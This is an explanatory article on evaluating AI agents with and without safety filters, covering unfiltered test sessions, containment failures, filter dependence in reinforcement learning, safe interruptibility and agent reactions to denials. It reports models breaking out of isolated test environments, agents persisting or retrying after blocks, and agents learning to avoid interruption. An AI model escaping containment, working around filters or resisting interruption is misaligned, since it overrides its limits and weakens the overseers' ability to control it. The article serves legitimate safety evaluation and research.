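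To turn these figures into a forecast, an evaluator would need to know how often such situations occur in ordinary use, which Anthropic says it doesn't know. If one session in 100 were like the security exercise, a 33% rate would mean about 3,300 harmful sessions in a million. If one in 10,000 were, it would mean 33. The true number would probably be lower in either case, because the AI model running the test adapts to the agent and tries to draw out misconduct. Some oversight schemes don't need a forecast because their designers score them by assuming worst-case behaviour by the agent.

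Sessions recorded without a filter are also useful for testing filters afterwards. Anthropic ran auto mode's classifier over three of the incidents, and it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of those of an unreleased research model. We can't convert these percentages into miss rates, because not every action was dangerous and the sessions would have changed after the first denial. In a limited number of reruns from the blocked steps, Opus 4.7 generally gave up on the real target, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

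### When isolation fails

A test with the filter off is safe only if the environment contains the damage. Containment failed in Anthropic's exercises because of a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that evaluators had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in the incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Evaluators also can't rely on noticing such failures afterwards. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of its four incidents. A second search, of about 481 million, found no others as serious.

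Anthropic has since added monitors that stop a test when a model probes the boundary of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that tests run with the filter off still block some actions. Dropping the stopped runs from the results would remove some of the agent's worst behaviour, so evaluators should count them as attempts and treat the harm they would have caused as unknown.

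## Does the filter change the agent behind it?

A filter may already have changed an agent before the agent is tested with the filter off, even if the test is well isolated. An agent can change because it was trained behind a filter, because its actions were denied during a session, or because it knows a filter exists. Each of these causes distorts different estimates and needs a different fix.

### Many unsafe actions, one safe outcome

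Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. An error can crash a drone or a car, so researchers often train with a filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

Suppose the filter caps a car's speed at 30 mph and the reward rises with speed. Requests for 31, 60 and 90 mph all produce 30 mph and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. Because the reward is the same, nothing in the agent's training steers it away from requesting 90 mph instead of 31.

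Many training methods use a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward an action will lead to, then adjust the policy to raise that prediction. Markgraf and colleagues prove that an accurate critic must give the same value to all the unsafe actions that the filter turns into one safe action, so its predictions give no direction for adjusting the policy among those actions. In their simulated quadrotor example, 50 updates without a filter brought the policy to the best action, which was also safe. When the filter was part of the environment, the policy settled on an unsafe action, which the filter replaced with a safe action that wasn't the best one. An inaccurate critic can do better here, because its errors may give these unsafe actions different values.

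Oh and colleagues prove that training behind a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run. A policy that is optimal behind the filter performs as well as the best safe policy, provided that it runs through the same filter afterwards. This is compatible with the quadrotor example, because the theorem covers the agent and filter together, while the example concerns the actions the agent itself proposes.

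A coding agent trained behind a filter could face a similar problem. The filter might return the same short refusal whether the agent tries to delete one shared branch or a whole cluster. The agent would learn that both commands waste a step, but not that deleting the cluster is far worse.

### Taking the shield away from Snake players

By 2022, researchers were removing filters, then usually called shields, from trained agents. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake with a shield that blocked moves that risked a collision. In some training runs, the agent also received a penalty for each blocked move, as large as the penalty for losing a game. One set of agents was trained with rewards that encouraged risky play, and each then played 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000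 without it.

| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four agents perform too similarly to tell apart. With it off, the agent that trained without a shield won 172 more games than the one that trained with a shield but no penalties. The agent with the most wins in the last column came third without the shield. A company that ranked these agents by their performance with the shield on would not have learned which to trust without it.

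The penalties recovered less than half of the difference. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the shield may have penalised moves that could lead to a crash later, which is harder to learn from than a crash itself. Other researchers scale the penalty to the size of the correction. If $a$ is the proposed action, $\phi(s,a)$ the action that runs and $w$ a chosen weight, the reward becomes

$$r - w\,\lVert a - \phi(s,a)\rVert^2.$$

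In the speed example with $w = 0.01$, the agent loses 1 point for requesting 40 mph and 36 points for requesting 90, so it has a reason to request lower speeds. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) found that this version worked best in its drone experiments. The paper warns that an agent may grow dependent on its filter, and that the penalty does not guarantee that all the agent's proposals will be safe. Its aim was good performance with the filter still in place, where dependence does no harm.

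An agent penalised for blocked actions during training learns to avoid whatever the filter recognises, but it receives no extra penalty for dangerous actions the filter misses. A low block count is therefore weaker evidence that this agent is safe than the same count would be for an agent that never trained against that filter.

Gradual removal worked much better in another experiment from the same year. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents on six grid-based tasks, such as reaching an exit without meeting a patrolling robot. Some agents lost their shield abruptly after 1,000 of 5,000 episodes. For others, the probability that the shield acted fell slowly from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of safety violations.

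| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never used | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept | 0 | 0 |

Here, agents that began training with a shield ended up safer than agents that never had one, the reverse of the Snake result. This is probably because these agents kept learning after the shield was removed, when they could still be penalized for their mistakes, whereas the Snake agents did not train further without theirs. An evaluator should therefore ask both whether the agent trained with a filter and whether it ever trained without one.

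### Robots that crash when the filter goes

The largest effect comes from teams of simulated robots. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) placed robots on a circle and gave each a goal on the opposite side, with obstacles in the middle. A central filter corrected the robots' actions during training, and the researchers then removed it.

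In the hardest setting, with three robots and four obstacles, robots trained behind the filter with a standard method called soft actor-critic (SAC) reached their goals in every episode but collided with something in 98.3% of them. They had learned to cross the arena without learning to avoid collisions.

The paper identifies two causes. One is action aliasing, which leads the critic to overvalue unsafe proposals. The other is that the filter keeps robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contain hardly any examples of how to get out of one. The remedy has a part for each:

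1. The robots learn only from the actions that ran, using a method called implicit Q-learning. It never asks the critic to value a proposal that the filter replaced.
2. The researchers invent near-collision states, such as a robot heading for a wall, and ask the filter what action it would allow there. They train the policy to imitate the answers. No robot has to enter these states, and nothing crashes.

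Gadipudi and colleagues removed one part at a time to see what each contributed. The last column shows results for the same policies, without further training, in a setting with 16 robots and two obstacles.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning from executed actions only | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC and imitating the filter | 0% | 13.0% |
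| Both parts of the remedy | 0% | 7.0% |
| Imitating the filter only | 0% | 2.0% |

Learning from executed actions removed most collisions among three robots but none among 16, where robots kept meeting situations that were not in the data. Imitation alone was the safest in a crowd, but fewer robots reached their goals (92.6%, compared with 99.6% with both parts).

When each robot sensed only its surroundings, the full method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes run without a filter across six settings. A version that saw the whole scene collided in up to 8.3% of episodes. By the rule of three, no collisions in 1,800 episodes puts the average collision rate below about 0.17%. Each setting had only 300 of those episodes, from three trained policies, so the upper limit for any one setting is about 1%.

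Gadipudi and colleagues also tested penalties by comparing their method with an earlier one that adds a penalty for each intervention and a reward for respecting the filter's constraints. In the hardest setting, it cut collisions from 98.3% to 44%, but only 11.4% of the robots reached their goals.

### Scoring proposals without running them

The same paper has a way to score an agent's unsafe proposals without executing any of them. Each of the filter's constraints, labelled $c$, has the form $a_c(x)^\top u \ge b_c(x)$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action, and $a_c$ and $b_c$ come from the positions of the robots and obstacles. If the policy proposes $\pi(x)$, its residual is

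$$\nu_c(x) = \max\big(0,\; b_c(x) - a_c(x)^\top \pi(x)\big).$$

The residual is zero if the proposal satisfies the constraint, and otherwise it is the amount by which the proposal falls short. For example, suppose the filter limits a robot's speed towards an obstacle, in metres per second, to three times its distance in metres from the safety margin. Half a metre from the margin, the limit is 1.5 metres per second, so a policy that proposes 2 metres per second has a residual of 0.5. A block count would increase by one whether the proposal exceeded the limit by a little or a lot.

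For robots that control their velocity directly, the residual also limits the chance of a collision. Let $\rho_c$ be the width of the safety margin and $\alpha$ the factor of three from the example. At any one step, the probability of crossing the whole margin is at most

$$\frac{C\,E_{\mathcal{D}}[\nu_c^2]}{(\alpha\rho_c)^2}.$$

The average is over $\mathcal{D}$, the states at which the evaluator scores the policy. $C$ comes from a coverage assumption, related to overlap, that the unfiltered robots visit no set of states more than $C$ times as often as the evaluator sampled it. If the unfiltered robots reach states that the evaluator never sampled, no finite $C$ exists and the bound fails. Unlike someone with only a log, the evaluator can sample states that the filter would never have allowed, because scoring a proposal doesn't require running it.

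Gadipudi and colleagues checked the theory on 75 trained policies. Every bound held, and among 21 policies for velocity-controlled robots, those with higher residuals at the sampled states generally collided more often (a rank correlation of 0.88). They measured $C$ by running the policies unfiltered in simulation, and a company that can't do that has to assume a value.

The bound is also loose. For one group of five-robot policies, the average residual gives a bound of roughly 4% on the chance of hitting a given obstacle at each step. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, these bounds add up to more than 100%, but the policies collided in only 0.7% of episodes. For robots that control their acceleration, as in the 98.3% result, the theory leaves so little of the margin that the researchers relied on measured collisions instead.

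The choice of states at which the residual is measured matters more than the formula used to compute it. During its own unfiltered episodes, a SAC policy had an average residual of 0.13, the same as a policy trained with the new method for a more crowded scene. Yet the SAC policy collided in every episode, and the other policy collided in 10.7% of them. At the sampled near-collision states, the SAC policy's residual was 0.78, while the other policy's was still 0.13. Averaging over ordinary driving probably obscures differences in the few moments that determine whether a robot crashes.

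Shell commands aren't measured in a unit like metres per second, so a coding agent can't have a residual in this sense. But its evaluators can use the same procedure. They can place the agent in saved or invented situations where a dangerous command is tempting, record what it proposes next, and run the filter on the proposal without executing it. This measures what the agent attempts in those situations, but not how often they occur or what damage would follow.

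### Q-learning, Sarsa and the red button

A filter can also teach an agent to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Outdoor work then averages at most 0.5, so a robot that includes the interruptions when it estimates its reward learns to stay indoors, even though its designers wanted it to bring in the boxes from outside.

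Whether the robot learns this depends on a small detail of the training method. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard ways of estimating the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Both move the estimate towards a target, made up of the reward $r$ and the discounted value of the next step:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

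Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Q-learning uses the best available next action, even if the agent took a different one. Sarsa uses the next action actually taken, which during an interruption is the one the person imposed.

Suppose the best next action is worth 10, the imposed one is worth 2, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and there is no immediate reward. Q-learning's target is 9 with or without an interruption. Sarsa's target is 9 normally and 1.8 when interrupted, so it averages 5.4 if interruptions happen half the time. A Sarsa agent would therefore prefer a worse route, worth 7, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually learns to act as if it would never be interrupted again, and that Sarsa in general does not. They fix Sarsa by updating with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed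 one.

An agent with this property would be useful to an evaluator, because interruptions would not permanently change its preferences. But the proof has two conditions that a safety filter usually breaks. First, the agent must treat the imposed action as its own. If it credits the outcome to the action it proposed, as in the speed example, aliasing returns even under Q-learning. Second, the agent must keep trying every action in every situation, so the interruptions can't always succeed. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps, which for a filter means letting dangerous actions through at random.

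It is also unclear how far the result extends to language-model agents, which developers often train with policy-gradient methods. These methods adjust the policy directly towards actions that earned more reward. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), they have the same weakness as Sarsa, although a simple modification sometimes fixes it.

Interruptions can cause the opposite bias to aliasing. Aliasing leaves an agent proposing unsafe actions that the filter has always corrected. But an agent that has learned to avoid places where a filter interferes may keep avoiding them, and the dangers there, after the filter is removed. Evaluators therefore can't correct for training behind a filter by assuming that the agent is always worse without it.

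### What a denial tells the agent

An agent that never trained behind a filter can still change its behavior during a session. From a denial, it learns that its actions are being checked, that this one was blocked, and sometimes why. Its next proposal comes from $\pi(a \mid \text{history, denial})$, but the evaluator wants to know $\pi(a \mid \text{history, result of the action})$. These distributions can differ even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

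Some designers write denials to produce this difference. *AgentVisor* (2026) describes a guard whose refusals name the rule the call broke, give the reason, list the conditions a new call must meet and restate the user's legitimate goal. The agent revises its call once, and the revised call runs immediately. This helps the agent get work done safely, but the guard has largely specified the second call, so that call is poor evidence of what the agent would have chosen by itself.

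How agents react depends heavily on the model. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met the limits of their environment, while its long-running model often kept trying. In the branch example, a model that stops would leave no record of what it would have done in the second and third repositories. A persistent model might spend the rest of the session on the first repository. Neither log would include the deletions that would have followed a success.

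Agents may persist after a block partly because they forget it. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. An agent that repeats a forbidden action after several hours may therefore have forgotten the earlier refusal, which the block log alone wouldn't show.

Models can react very differently to a refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested six agents on questions that the available documents couldn't answer. With an ordinary search tool, three of the agents (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5) declined to answer 24.4% of the time on average. When the tool refused and explained why, they declined 83.7% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. Search-R1, whose training had never rewarded "unknown" as an answer, declined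 in under 1% of episodes. A search tool's refusal isn't a safety block, and an agent may reasonably treat the two differently. Still, the models differed enough that it would be risky to measure one model's reaction to denials and use it to correct another model's log.

Some apparent reactions to a filter are chance. In the LeanGuard experiment, Qwen3.8-27B, one of the five models, completed 75.9% of its tasks when the guard gave bare refusals and 71.2% when it gave explanations. Sankar and colleagues looked at the 43 tasks that it solved only with bare refusals. In 35 of them, the guard set to give explanations had never issued a denial, so explanations can't account for those failures. A safer comparison starts at the first denial and leaves out sessions without one.

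### Caution or reliance?

An agent can know about a filter before the filter blocks any of its actions, because its instructions mention it or because it recognises the product it is running in. This knowledge could affect the agent in two opposite ways. It may become more careful, since a dangerous action would probably fail and somebody might read the record. Or it may rely on the filter and check its own actions less.

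The evidence for caution is mostly indirect. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that a drone controller flew more smoothly when it had trained with its filter, but it adapted through training and was not told about the filter. Anthropic's reruns with a language model are closer to direct evidence, since a notice that access was not permitted made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to engage a real company. That notice was about permission, though, and an agent might respect a prohibition but be indifferent to a filter, or the reverse.

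*Search Engines Never Say No* reports that advance information and refusals can affect different models. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, an instruction in the prompt raised the share of questions they declined from 1.4% to 17.3%, far more than the tool's refusal did. For the three agents that obeyed refusals, the instruction raised that share only from 24.4% to 32.3%. So a model that barely reacts to being blocked may still behave differently when its instructions describe the filter.

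The strongest evidence that agents come to rely on a filter is from the Snake players and the robots that crashed once their filter was removed. Both learned this dependence in training. The robots had no concept of a filter, so telling them it was gone would have changed nothing. A language model could be different, because it can read that a check is active and be less careful in that session only. The 2026 robot results make dependence through training a real concern, but they aren't evidence that mentioning a filter in a model's instructions has the same effect.

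A company could measure that effect without letting any blocked action run. It would keep the filter on in every session, but tell the agent about it in a random half and tell the agent in the other half that nothing will block its actions. The filter itself doesn't change what the agent sees until it first blocks an action, so the company can compare the share of sessions with a dangerous attempt in each half. In the branch example, twice as many sessions would include an attempt when the agent expects the filter, and the company would conclude that this agent relies on it.

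The comparison has two weaknesses. A false alarm early in a session reveals the filter to the agent, so the company has to stop counting at that point. The second half of the sessions also depends on the agent believing a false statement, and a capable agent may not. If the agent suspects a test, the difference between the halves will understate the effect of the belief.

### Which estimates survive

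These influences don't bias an estimate of the attempt rate with the filter in place, because that rate describes the agent as it is, including its training, knowledge and reactions. The table shows where each influence biases estimates of the other estimands taken from the filtered log.

| Estimand | Denials | Knowledge of the filter | Training behind the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate, filter on | No bias | No bias | No bias |
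| Harm of a single miss | After the blocked action | No bias | No bias |
| Silent absence | After the first block | No bias | No bias |
| Belief that nothing will be blocked | After the first block | From the start | No bias |
| Training without a filter | After the first block | From the start | From the start |

"No bias" in the last two columns means the influence is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. If a company silently loses its filter, its agent still expects one and was trained behind one, so an estimate for silent absence should include both effects.

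Testing the agent with the filter off removes the effect of the denials, and changing its instructions removes the effect of its knowing about the filter, if it believes them. Neither change undoes the effects of training with a filter. If developers trained the deployed model behind a filter, running it unfiltered shows what that model does, but they would have to train a second model without the filter to learn how the first would have turned out without it. Könighofer and colleagues could do this because a crash in Snake does no harm. For a large coding agent, a second training run would be expensive and would need an isolated environment where the agent could make mistakes safely.
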